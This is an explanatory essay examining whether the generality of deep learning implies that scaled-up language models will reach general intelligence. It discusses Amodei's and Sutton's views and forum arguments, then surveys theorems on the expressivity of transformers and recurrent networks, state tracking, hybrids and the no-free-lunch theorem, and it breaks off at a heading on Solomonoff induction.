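# Do general learning principles determine which architectures reach general intelligence?

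## The claim and the inference behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and perform roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions differ, and many forecasters use the term without defining it. Most current attempts to build AGI rely on deep learning, a family of techniques in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a large neural network until the network's outputs fit a body of data. The best-known products of deep learning are large language models (LLMs), which learn mostly by predicting text and underlie chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

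Many people expect LLMs to reach general intelligence if they are made larger and trained for longer. One common argument is that deep learning is a general way of learning and LLMs are deep learning, so LLMs will reach general intelligence. Few people state it this baldly, but a good deal of forecasting depends on something like it, and researchers disagree sharply about whether the conclusion follows. Some think a network's internal design hardly matters once the network is large enough, while others think current designs or training methods lack something that more scale will not supply.

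### One forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a forecast of this kind in February 2026. He thinks AGI is "just a few years away", according to the episode notes of the Dwarkesh Podcast. In the interview, he said that he still held the hypothesis from his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its gist is that clever techniques and new methods do not matter very much, and that only a few things do. He listed seven: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, the quality and spread of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as everything grows, and two conditions for keeping the arithmetic stable.

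No architecture appears on that list. Amodei also said that the document was not specifically about language models. He recalled that they were then one line of work among many, and that other researchers were scaling up game-playing systems or working on robotics. So the hypothesis covers a very wide class of systems, while the forecast is about the ones that Anthropic and its rivals are building now. Amodei also cites steady gains from scale as evidence for the forecast, first in text prediction and more recently in reinforcement learning. The general argument still leaves a gap between the hypothesis and the forecast, and the timing matters to him. Fortune (2026) reported that he spends more cautiously than the largest data-centre builders because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

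### Architecture, training and scaling laws

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The designer chooses the architecture, meaning which operations the network performs and how they connect, before training sets the weights. *Magna Alta Doctrina*, an online essay on neural networks, compares them to ordinary digital circuits, in which a connection is either present or absent. Connections in a neural network have strengths that can change smoothly, so a computer can move through the space of possible circuits in small steps.

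The training objective gives those steps a direction. For a language model the basic objective is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, as MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* explains. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each weight w, the computer works out how much the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a little the other way:

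w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The computer repeats this with new text a very large number of times. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Architecture, objective, data and learning algorithm together make up a method, and "large language model" in a forecast normally means a whole method.

Nearly all well-known LLMs use the transformer architecture. In a transformer, each position in a text draws on earlier positions through attention, a learned weighting of how much each earlier token matters for the current one. A recurrent network, the main older alternative, processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size state, which must hold everything the network will need later. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, but its memory use grows with the length of the text.

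A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as a model gets more of something, such as computation C. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, A is the coefficient and α is the exponent. Suppose two architectures have the same floor and the same exponent of 0.05, but one has a coefficient 5% higher. To reach the same loss, the worse one needs 1.05^(1/0.05), or about 2.7, times as much computation. This ratio, the compute multiplier, stays the same at every scale, so a developer could make up for it with a bigger budget. Now suppose that the coefficients match but the exponents are 0.050 and 0.055, and that the two architectures are level at some starting budget. To match the better architecture at 100 times that budget, the worse one needs about 1.6 times as much computation. At a million times the starting budget it needs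 about four times as much, and the gap keeps widening. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.) Whether real architectures differ in the coefficient or in the exponent therefore matters a great deal to anyone who says that architecture washes out.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A forecaster who starts from "deep learning is general" may mean any of three things. The existence claim is that some deep learning system can reach general intelligence. The indifference claim is that, given enough scale, all architectures that meet a few basic conditions will perform about equally well. The method claim is that one particular method, such as a scaled-up transformer trained on text and then on rewards, will reach general intelligence.

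The existence claim does not entail the method claim. Even if at least one deep-learning system can reach general intelligence, that leaves open which one, and the class of such systems is enormous. The word "general" makes this gap easier to miss, because it can describe a procedure for producing systems even when the systems themselves are not general. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the computer scientist, Patel passed on an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. Google DeepMind's MuZero was a general framework for learning games, but each training run produced a specialist in one game. Sutton replied that DeepMind had never set out to build one agent for all the games, and that the underlying idea was "totally general". Both can be right, because Ord's point concerns the systems the framework produced and Sutton's concerns the idea behind it.

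Adding the indifference claim strengthens the forecaster's argument but doesn't complete it. If some deep-learning system can reach general intelligence, and architectures end up about equal, then a transformer can too, provided that it has enough scale and the same objective, data and learning algorithm as the successful system. These conditions are demanding. The successful system might learn from years of acting in the world, while the LLM in the forecast learns mainly from text, and the indifference claim doesn't imply that the two kinds of training are interchangeable. Enough scale might also cost more than anyone can pay. And the indifference claim alone doesn't imply that any system will succeed, since every architecture could stall at the same level.

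Without relying on the indifference claim, a forecaster could instead believe that architecture matters a lot and that the transformer happens to be one of the good ones. This belief requires evidence about transformers in particular, and the general principle offers very little support for it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Amodei described his hypothesis as basically the same as a better-known one by Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. He attributed this mainly to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them will stay constant, in which case building in their own knowledge of a subject is one of the few ways to improve performance. But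 over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others.

He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned to estimate how good a position is by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to systems based on hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers had looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" and other hand-designed features,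 which deep networks later displaced.

Sutton advises researchers to favour search and learning, the two kinds of technique that seem to him to scale without limit. He says they should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

Sutton does not say which architecture to use. He comes closest when he remarks that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small pattern detector at every place in an image, so it builds in a very useful assumption about space. Sutton gives no rule for telling how much structure of this kind is too much. His speech example makes it even harder to draw a claim about methods from the essay. A forecaster in the 1980s could have reasoned that statistical learning with lots of computation wins, that hidden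 Markov models are statistical learning with lots of computation, and that hidden Markov models would therefore solve speech recognition. The principle held up well, but deep learning later produced what Sutton calls "dramatically better" systems.

The essay's evidence is four histories that Sutton picked, each from a field where success was fairly easy to score. It does not count general methods that used a lot of computation and achieved little. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a commentary on the essay, accepts the lesson for problems that resemble search and learning and asks where that set of problems ends. Nobody has defined that boundary precisely, and a forecast about the full range of human cognitive tasks depends on where it lies.

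Readers have also interpreted the essay in quite different ways. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, given how many faults in LLMs still have no known fix. The soft reading is a summary of the past and doesn't cover transformers. The hard reading is close to the indifference claim, but a forecaster still has to add the assumption that the system being scaled has the right data and objective.

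Her own argument concerns data. Sutton warned about the knowledge of the researchers who design a system, and his warning does not cover the knowledge in its training data. A chess or Go program can generate as much data as it needs by playing, but text has to come from people, so on her account scaling up LLMs has increased their dependence on human knowledge. She adds in her slides that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer but cannot supply new facts. One of her examples is weaker than the rest. She treats OpenAI's privileged access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as a sign that task-specific human knowledge is still the best strategy, but she also notes reports that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without such access. Mathematics is also closer to Go than to history or law, because a computer can often check an answer without human help. Her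 argument is strongest in subjects where the system has to learn human knowledge itself.

### Sutton's own view of language models

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to scale up LLMs, as Patel told Sutton in the 2025 interview. Sutton disagrees. He complained that LLMs start "in the wrong place"; the episode's title attributes to him the view that they are "a dead end", but that wording is Patel's. An LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen in the world after it acts, and in his view it has no goal that would make one action better than another. He wants systems that act, observe the consequences and keep adjusting for as long as they run. He was less categorical about whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from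 experience to overtake them.

Patel asked Sutton why an LLM could not be the starting point for that kind of learning. Patel argued that a model trained on human text gets some answers right from the start, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward, and that models trained this way had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He conceded that nothing in principle prevents a researcher from starting with human knowledge and adding scalable learning later, but he thinks this has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

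That is a historical argument, and how widely it applies is uncertain for the same reasons as the essay's argument. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask objects that imitation saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that throwing away what humanity and evolution have already learned would amount to running evolution again from scratch. If Trask is right, a purist reading of Sutton's principle could fail for lack of computation, the resource the principle is about.

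In summarising the interview, Patel says that LLMs will need "some new architecture" to learn on the job. "Architecture" is misleading in the strict sense used here, because most of what Sutton criticises is the objective (predicting what people say), the data (human text) and the learning algorithm (weights that stop changing after training). Someone could fully accept the indifference claim about architectures and still share his doubts about the method. Sutton does describe the broad layout of an agent, which needs a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a way of perceiving its situation and a model of what its actions will lead to. He did not say there what kind of network should fill each role.

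He made a similar argument in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said LLMs are a positive example of the bitter lesson because they allowed an enormous increase in scale, but also a negative one because the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. Contrary to a common misreading, he added, the lesson allows "fancy algorithms", as long as they improve with more computation. Sutton now has a commercial stake in the question, though a much smaller one than Amodei has on the other side. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually.

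### Two statements from the forums

Two comments from online discussions among AI enthusiasts and researchers show how little the phrase "deep learning" specifies, even when the people using it are very optimistic about deep learning.

In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, during an argument about whether gene editing could make adults more intelligent, the LessWrong user jacob_cannell said that brains and artificial networks work on the same core principles. An opponent objected that deep learning is a pretty specific thing. Cannell replied that it is extremely general, describing it as efficient approximate Bayesian inference over a space of circuits. That is, training begins with a vast range of possible circuits and shifts towards those that account well for the data. He added that this does not imply any specific architecture, and does not even strongly imply a specific learning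 algorithm.

This reply makes the existence claim easier to believe but the method claim harder to derive. A wider definition of deep learning is more likely to include something that can reach general intelligence, but classifying LLMs as deep learning then gives less information about them. Cannell is confident that capabilities come from computation and data. He also holds that a small amount of code fixes an artificial network's starting point much as genes fix a brain's, and that transformers were a small and fairly predictable improvement on other architectures of the time. These are further empirical beliefs that don't follow from his definition of deep learning. One of his opponents accepted the existence claim, that learning systems could become generally intelligent, but argued that different training setups lead to different cognitive algorithms, only some of which are general.

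The other comment comes from a 2023 discussion of GPT-4 and is apparently by the essayist Gwern Branwen (the writer mentions having written extensively about GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis). Someone had asked whether there are no architectures hugely better than the transformer, or whether transformers, recurrent networks and the rest are just closely related. Branwen gave the second answer, arguing that current architectures are much alike and that their inductive biases (built-in preferences among hypotheses that fit the data equally well) stop mattering at scales developers can already reach, provided that signals and gradients pass through the network without exploding or vanishing. But Branwen was also "quite certain" that hugely superior architectures exist, with better exponents and constants, even if no single one beats today's by a wide margin on both.

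So Branwen accepts the indifference claim for the architectures people have built so far but rejects it for those they could build. These positions are consistent, though people who quote only the first may miss the second. The supporting examples are mostly architectures that seemed to have failed but were later made to work. Deep stacks of plain, fully connected layers became competitive once researchers added normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. Generative adversarial networks, image generators that most of the field had abandoned as unstable, worked well once somebody scaled them up. These cases are good evidence that an architecture's apparent failure can be a fixable training problem, but much weaker evidence that the repaired architectures are equally efficient. Published scaling curves for older recurrent networks look worse than those for transformers.

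### What would count as evidence

Any working example would establish the existence claim. The human brain might already be one, if brains learn by the same principle as artificial networks, a point Cannell and his opponents argued about. A theorem could also help, but it would have to show both that some network can represent the right function and that the function is learnable, meaning that training finds the right weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. Evidence against the existence claim is hard to find, because one system's failure doesn't show that the others in its class would fail.

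The natural test of the indifference claim is a controlled comparison that holds the data, objective and computation fixed and changes only the architecture. Equal scaling exponents with modest differences in coefficient would support the claim. Different exponents would count against it, as would a task that one architecture learns easily and another cannot learn at any size. Similar internal representations across architectures would support it somewhat, although two networks can arrive at the same representation using very different amounts of computation. These tests cover only architectures that people have already built and tuned, so they cannot rule out the better ones that Branwen expects.

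The most direct evidence about the method claim is performance across the full range of tasks that people do, including tasks that developers did not train for and tasks that take weeks of learning on the job. An ability that stays flat while scale grows and other abilities improve would count against the claim. A proof that the architecture cannot carry out some computation that general intelligence requires would also count against it, unless external tools could do that computation. The claim is hard to test because developers keep changing the method. They have already added reinforcement learning to text prediction, and some future LLM may keep updating its weights while it works. To make a testable forecast, a forecaster has to say in advance which changed systems would still count as large language models. If any successful system containing a transformer would count, the method claim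 is not much stronger than the existence claim.

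## Theorems on what architectures can compute

An architecture's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute with some setting of its weights. Some theorems show that very different architectures can all compute practically anything, while others identify tasks that one architecture can do and another can't. These results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about size, numerical precision and running time.

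A version of the shell game illustrates the differences. Five cups of different colours stand in a row, and somebody swaps two of them at a time. There are 10 possible swaps and 120 possible arrangements. The task is to work out the final arrangement from a list of n swaps. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this game as an example of state tracking, which means following how a situation changes through a sequence of actions. Other examples are following the variables in a computer program and following a chess game from a list of moves.

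### Universal approximation

The best-known expressivity result is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989 and Kurt Hornik generalised in 1991. It concerns a plain network with one hidden layer, which computes

G(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N

Here x is a list of input numbers, N is the number of hidden units, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, such as a cube, and any tolerance ε > 0, some N and some setting of the weights make |G(x) − f(x)| smaller than ε everywhere in the region. Cybenko proved this for an S-shaped σ that rises from 0 to 1, and Hornik proved it for any continuous, bounded, nonconstant σ.

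With a single input, the theorem holds because subtracting one steep S-curve from another leaves a bump, and a row of bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. A tighter tolerance needs more and narrower bumps. This construction becomes impractical with many inputs, since dividing each of 10 inputs into 10 intervals already gives 10 billion cells to fill. Many functions need far fewer units than that, but the theorem puts no limit on N. It also provides no way to find the weights and doesn't establish whether training will find them.

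The theorem guarantees that some network gets the final arrangement right for every list of exactly 20 swaps. There are 10²⁰ such lists, and a network could satisfy the theorem by storing the answer to each one. That network would have no input for a 21st swap. The theorem doesn't distinguish it from a network that has captured the rule for swapping cups.

### Turing completeness

Results about inputs of any length usually involve Turing machines. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Turing machines can carry out any computation that a digital computer can. An architecture is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some setting of the architecture's weights reproduces what that machine does.

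Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing complete. Their networks store a Turing machine's tape in the base-4 digits of a number. To add a symbol, the network divides the number by 4 and puts a new digit in front; to remove one, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit. Two such numbers represent the full tape, one for the symbols to the left of the current position and one for the rest. Each stored symbol makes the number longer, so the proof needs unlimited precision as well as unlimited time.

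Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes a recurrent network a finite-state machine, because B bits of state allow at most 2^B states. Such a network can still track the cups, because their 120 arrangements fit into 7 bits. But it cannot check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, since that requires counting without limit.

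An unlimited external tape restores Turing completeness. Zubić and colleagues prove that a small finite controller can simulate any Turing machine if it can read, write and move one cell at a time on such a tape. A tool with finite memory and a finite interface adds little, because a network can simulate a tool with M possible memory states by adding about log₂ M bits to its own state. The computational power in these constructions comes from the unlimited memory, and the network attached to it can be very simple.

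A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by using its own output as the tape. Before answering, it produces intermediate text, known as chain of thought, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) describes how the simulation works. Each output token records one step of the Turing machine, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the past moves to work out where the machine is, finds the most recent step at which it was in the same place, and looks up the symbol it wrote then.

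Such proofs depend on how the mathematician idealises the transformer. Many use "hard" attention, which ignores every position except those with the highest score, whereas real models use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position. The survey cites a 2026 proof that softmax transformers are Turing complete, given unlimited steps and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that, in this construction, the transformer has to write a number of tokens exponential in t to simulate a machine that runs for t steps. The precision therefore grows in proportion to t, and the number of tokens makes long simulations impractical.

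Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is much closer to practice. It uses softmax attention and rounded numbers and needs only about as many tokens as the Turing machine takes steps. But the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest running time it has to handle, so no single network covers every computation. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break some earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. So for any computation of realistic length, some transformer of moderate size could carry it out by writing down the steps.

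### Tracking the cups in a single pass

The results are different when a transformer has to answer immediately. It must then compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the list of swaps is, and each layer processes all positions at once. Complexity theorists analyse this kind of computation with circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates with any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

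Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a fixed-depth transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length n can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. The proof replaces each operation in each layer with a small circuit. Attention has to average up to n numbers, which majority gates can do at fixed depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has fixed depth.

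Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC1. David Barrington proved this in the 1980s by turning logical formulas into shuffles. His construction applies shuffle A if the first statement is true and leaves the cups alone if it is false, and does the same with shuffle B for the second statement. To compute "both are true", it performs A, then B, then undoes A, then undoes B. If either statement is false, the shuffles cancel and the cups return to their original order. If both are true, and A and B are well chosen, the cups end up in a different order, which can stand for "true" in the next part of the formula. Each level of nesting makes the list of shuffles about four times longer, so its length stays polynomial when the number of levels is logarithmic. The construction needs at least five cups. With four or fewer, these combinations always cancel once they are nested deeply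 enough, and TC0 circuits can track the cups.

So if a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through lists of every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it as of the August 2026 survey, which lists as open even whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. A proof seemed very far away when Tell (2025) told students in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* that nobody could prove that even NEXP, a far larger class than NC1, contains a problem outside TC0. In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of a major separation, VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. But the proof concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it provides no technique for separating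 the traditional classes.

A transformer whose depth and precision stay fixed as the input grows cannot track the cups at every length in one pass, whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ. It can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit that tracked the cups could, because if every 1 swaps the first two cups and every 0 swaps the last two, the order of the first two gives the answer.

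Depth matters more than these theorems might suggest, because a small amount is enough to solve the cup problem. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so a list of a million swaps takes 20 rounds. Building on earlier constructions, Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine in one pass if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A model with 100 layers might therefore be deep enough for very long lists.

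It is hard to establish whether developers are adding depth as inputs get longer, because the large labs have stopped publishing the figures. In a comment thread at Computational Complexity (2025), a blog on complexity theory, one reader thought the number of layers had grown roughly in step with the number of weights, while another thought the recent trend was towards shallower and wider networks. Even with the figures, a limit that holds for fixed depth and unlimited input length wouldn't give the length at which a particular model will start making mistakes.

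### Which recurrent networks can track the cups

A traditional recurrent network can do the task easily in principle. It keeps the current arrangement in its state and updates it after each swap, so 7 bits are enough for a list of swaps of any length. But each update has to wait for the previous one, which makes training on long texts slow.

Linear recurrent networks avoid the wait. Leaving aside the step that stores new information, such a network multiplies its state S by a matrix A at each token:

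S_t = S_{t−1} · A_t

A computer can multiply the matrices in pairs and then multiply the results in pairs, so it can process a long text largely in parallel. But the type of matrix limits what a model can compute. Merrill and colleagues explain that S4 and Mamba, two early designs, stay within TC0, as transformers do. S4 applies the same matrix at every token, so the matrix cannot depend on which swap comes next. Mamba's matrix changes from token to token, but it is diagonal, so it only rescales each number separately. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but where the cups end up depends on the order of the swaps.

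A later design called DeltaNet uses matrices that can mix the numbers. A small change to it, which other researchers introduced, makes it able to track state. Take the vector k = (1, −1)/√2. The original update can produce

I − kkᵀ = ½ · [1 1; 1 1]

which replaces two stored numbers with their average and so loses track of which was which. (I is the matrix that changes nothing, and the semicolon separates rows.) Doubling the second term gives

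I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges the two numbers. With five cups, k has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the places of the two cups being swapped and 0 elsewhere. Merrill and colleagues build this version into Olmo Hybrid, and they point out that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, three other recent models with recurrent layers, use the version without the doubling. So a factor of two can matter more to state tracking than the choice between recurrence and attention, and a claim about "recurrent networks" in general may be too broad to be true.

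### The limit on copying

A recurrent network with a state of b bits cannot read and then exactly repeat every text of m bits if m is larger than b. The proof relies on no unproved assumption. There are 2^m possible texts, but the state can take only 2^b values, so at least two texts must leave the network in the same state. Its output will then be the same for both, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

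Tracking the cups avoids this problem, because the network can discard the list of swaps and keep only the current arrangement. Copying is hard because every detail of the text might matter later. Looking up a single fact in a long document is hard for the same reason if the question comes after the document. If the question comes first, the network can store the relevant passage and ignore the rest. The order doesn't matter for a transformer, because it can attend to every earlier token when the question arrives.

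Merrill and colleagues give the state of one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid as about 1 mebibyte, or almost 9 million bits. A standard attention layer in a comparable model needs 512 mebibytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. Yet a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the counting argument alone would allow a single recurrent layer to hold roughly half a million tokens, and a model has many layers. The bound is therefore loose for models of this size. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that capacity training makes usable.

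### Intermediate steps and their cost

Chain of thought removes the transformer's difficulty with the cups. After each swap, the model writes down the new arrangement. It then finds the latest arrangement and the next swap on the list, and looks up the result in a table of 1,200 entries (120 arrangements × 10 swaps). A fixed number of layers can do each of these steps, however long the list is.

But 1,000 swaps now take about 1,000 sequential passes through the network instead of one. How much the steps extend what the network can compute depends on how fast their number grows with the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results, and those below assume that precision grows with the logarithm of n.

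| Intermediate steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every linear-time function, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps use hard attention. A logarithmic number of steps leaves the transformer inside TC0, so it still cannot solve the cup problem at every length (again assuming TC0 and NC1 differ). The written steps also take up memory, because the model has to keep them available to attention. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse a way to reduce this memory use, in which the model occasionally writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The context then has to hold only the working memory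 the computation needs at any one time, not its whole history. The saving is very large for a long calculation that needs little working memory.

Intermediate steps don't help a recurrent network with copying. Once it has processed the text, everything it writes comes from the same b bits of state, so it cannot recover a detail that the state has lost unless it processes the text again or can read it from an external tape. Chain of thought thus makes up for a transformer's lack of sequential computation but not for a recurrent network's lack of memory. Developers can remove this advantage of the transformer by giving the recurrent network a suitable tool.

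### What hybrids add

A hybrid model, which mixes attention layers with recurrent layers, can both track cups and look things up. Merrill and colleagues also prove that it can do a task, which they call state-based recall, that neither kind of layer can do alone. For example, each cup might cover a slip of paper with a page number from a long book. After somebody shuffles the cups, the task is to report what is written on the page whose number is now under the first cup. A computer program does the same thing when it swaps the values of several variables and then uses one of them to pick an item from a long list.

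Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, a pure transformer cannot do this task in one pass for every length, because it cannot track the cups. A recurrent network whose state is too small to store the book cannot do it either. A hybrid can do it with one group of recurrent layers and one group of attention layers, in either order. The recurrent layers can track the shuffle before attention looks up the right page, or attention can look up all five pages before the recurrent layers shuffle the results. It is an open question whether alternating several times between the two kinds of layers would let a hybrid do more.

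A second theorem covers a whole complexity class. Adding blank tokens after a model's input gives it more room to compute without adding weights. With a polynomial number of blanks, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 (in a version that requires a simple rule for building the circuits), and Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve every problem in the corresponding version of NC1. Their proof uses Barrington's theorem. The attention layers translate the problem into a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the recurrent layers carry them out. As a result, a hybrid with enough blanks can work out whether a logical formula of any length is true.

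Both theorems assume hard attention and precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. The hybrid's advantage over the transformer applies to a single pass. A transformer with chain of thought can also do the task with the book, by writing out each arrangement of the cups and then looking up the page. The hybrid saves those steps, which could help a lot in a system that has to track many things at once, but the theorems don't establish how often such tasks come up in ordinary text or in people's work.

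### What the theorems imply about the forecast

Universality gives the existence claim some support. If what human brains do is computable, there are weights with which some neural network could do it too. But universality is almost useless for choosing an architecture, because very different systems have it. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. A recurrent network is Turing complete if its numbers can be arbitrarily precise, and so is a small finite controller with a tape. Every ordinary programming language is Turing complete too, and nobody takes that as evidence that a particular program will become intelligent. The argument that transformers will reach general intelligence because they can compute anything therefore applies equally well to systems nobody expects to succeed.

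The limits are more informative about architecture, and they count against the strongest form of the indifference claim. If TC0 and NC1 differ, making a fixed-depth transformer wider will never let it track five cups at every length in one pass, while a recurrent network with 7 bits of state can. A defender of the claim can reply that scaling up normally includes adding layers, and that it is enough for the number of layers to grow logarithmically with length. This is a good reply for state tracking, but one architecture may still need more depth, steps or memory than another for the same task.

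Some limit of this kind probably applies to every architecture that developers can train at scale. Merrill and colleagues describe a trade-off between expressivity and parallel computation. If a model could solve every problem in P in a single pass, developers could not efficiently parallelise its training over long texts, assuming another standard conjecture, that NC (the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly) is smaller than P. They conclude that designers should aim for as much expressivity as parallel training allows, and that transformers fall short because hybrids can compute more and are about as easy to parallelise. This is a serious argument for changing the architecture, but a much weaker argument that transformers cannot reach general intelligence, because it concerns what a model does in one pass.

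The limits on a single pass concern the worst case. A model fails if it makes a mistake on any input of any length, and people would fail such a test too. An LLM in use can also take many passes, writing intermediate steps and calling external tools, and its developers count both as part of the method. With a polynomial number of intermediate steps, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P. To rule out LLMs on expressivity alone, a sceptic would therefore have to argue that general intelligence requires computations beyond P, and then explain how human brains perform them.

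## Theorems on what can be learned

A network that can represent a task may still fail to learn it. Learning theory studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs before it can answer correctly on new cases. Forecasters can misread its theorems by treating a result about an ideal learner as evidence for today's methods, or a hardness result as proof that no method can succeed.

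### No free lunch

Consider functions that turn three bits into one. There are eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner has seen five inputs with their correct outputs:

000 → 0, 001 → 1, 010 → 1, 011 → 0, 100 → 1

It now has to predict the outputs for 101, 110 and 111. Each could be 0 or 1, so eight functions still fit the data. A natural guess is that the output is 1 when the input contains an odd number of 1s, which gives 0, 0 and 1. Of the eight functions, one agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. That makes 12 correct predictions out of 24, or 50%. Every other set of predictions has the same average, including the opposite of the odd-number rule.

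David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. Every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains why a learner can't get around this by choosing assumptions that worked on earlier problems. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, earlier successes carry no information about the next problem. So any learner that beats chance must start with an inductive bias that did not come from its data.

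Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that Wolpert's average describes a world very unlike the real one. They are replying to people who conclude that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. If all functions are equally likely, nearly every dataset is noise. For a random string of any length, the chance that some program at least 21 bits shorter will print it is less than one in a million. Real data have far more structure. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most of the labels shrank well below their original size, even counting the space needed to store the network and its corrections.

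They also tested whether a specialised architecture can learn outside its specialty. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Convolution relies on neighbouring pixels being related, which makes no sense for a table, but the networks still predicted well.

They also calculated, for the choice of architecture, that a developer with 20,000 held-out examples could pick the best of 100 million models and be more than 99% sure that its true error was within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. The data needed for this choice grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the computation needed to train the candidates grows in proportion to their number, so a search over architectures can still take a lot of computation.

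The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore a poor argument against general-purpose learners. It also does not support the idea that any flexible learner will work. A learner's bias has to suit the world, and its architecture can be one source of that bias.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

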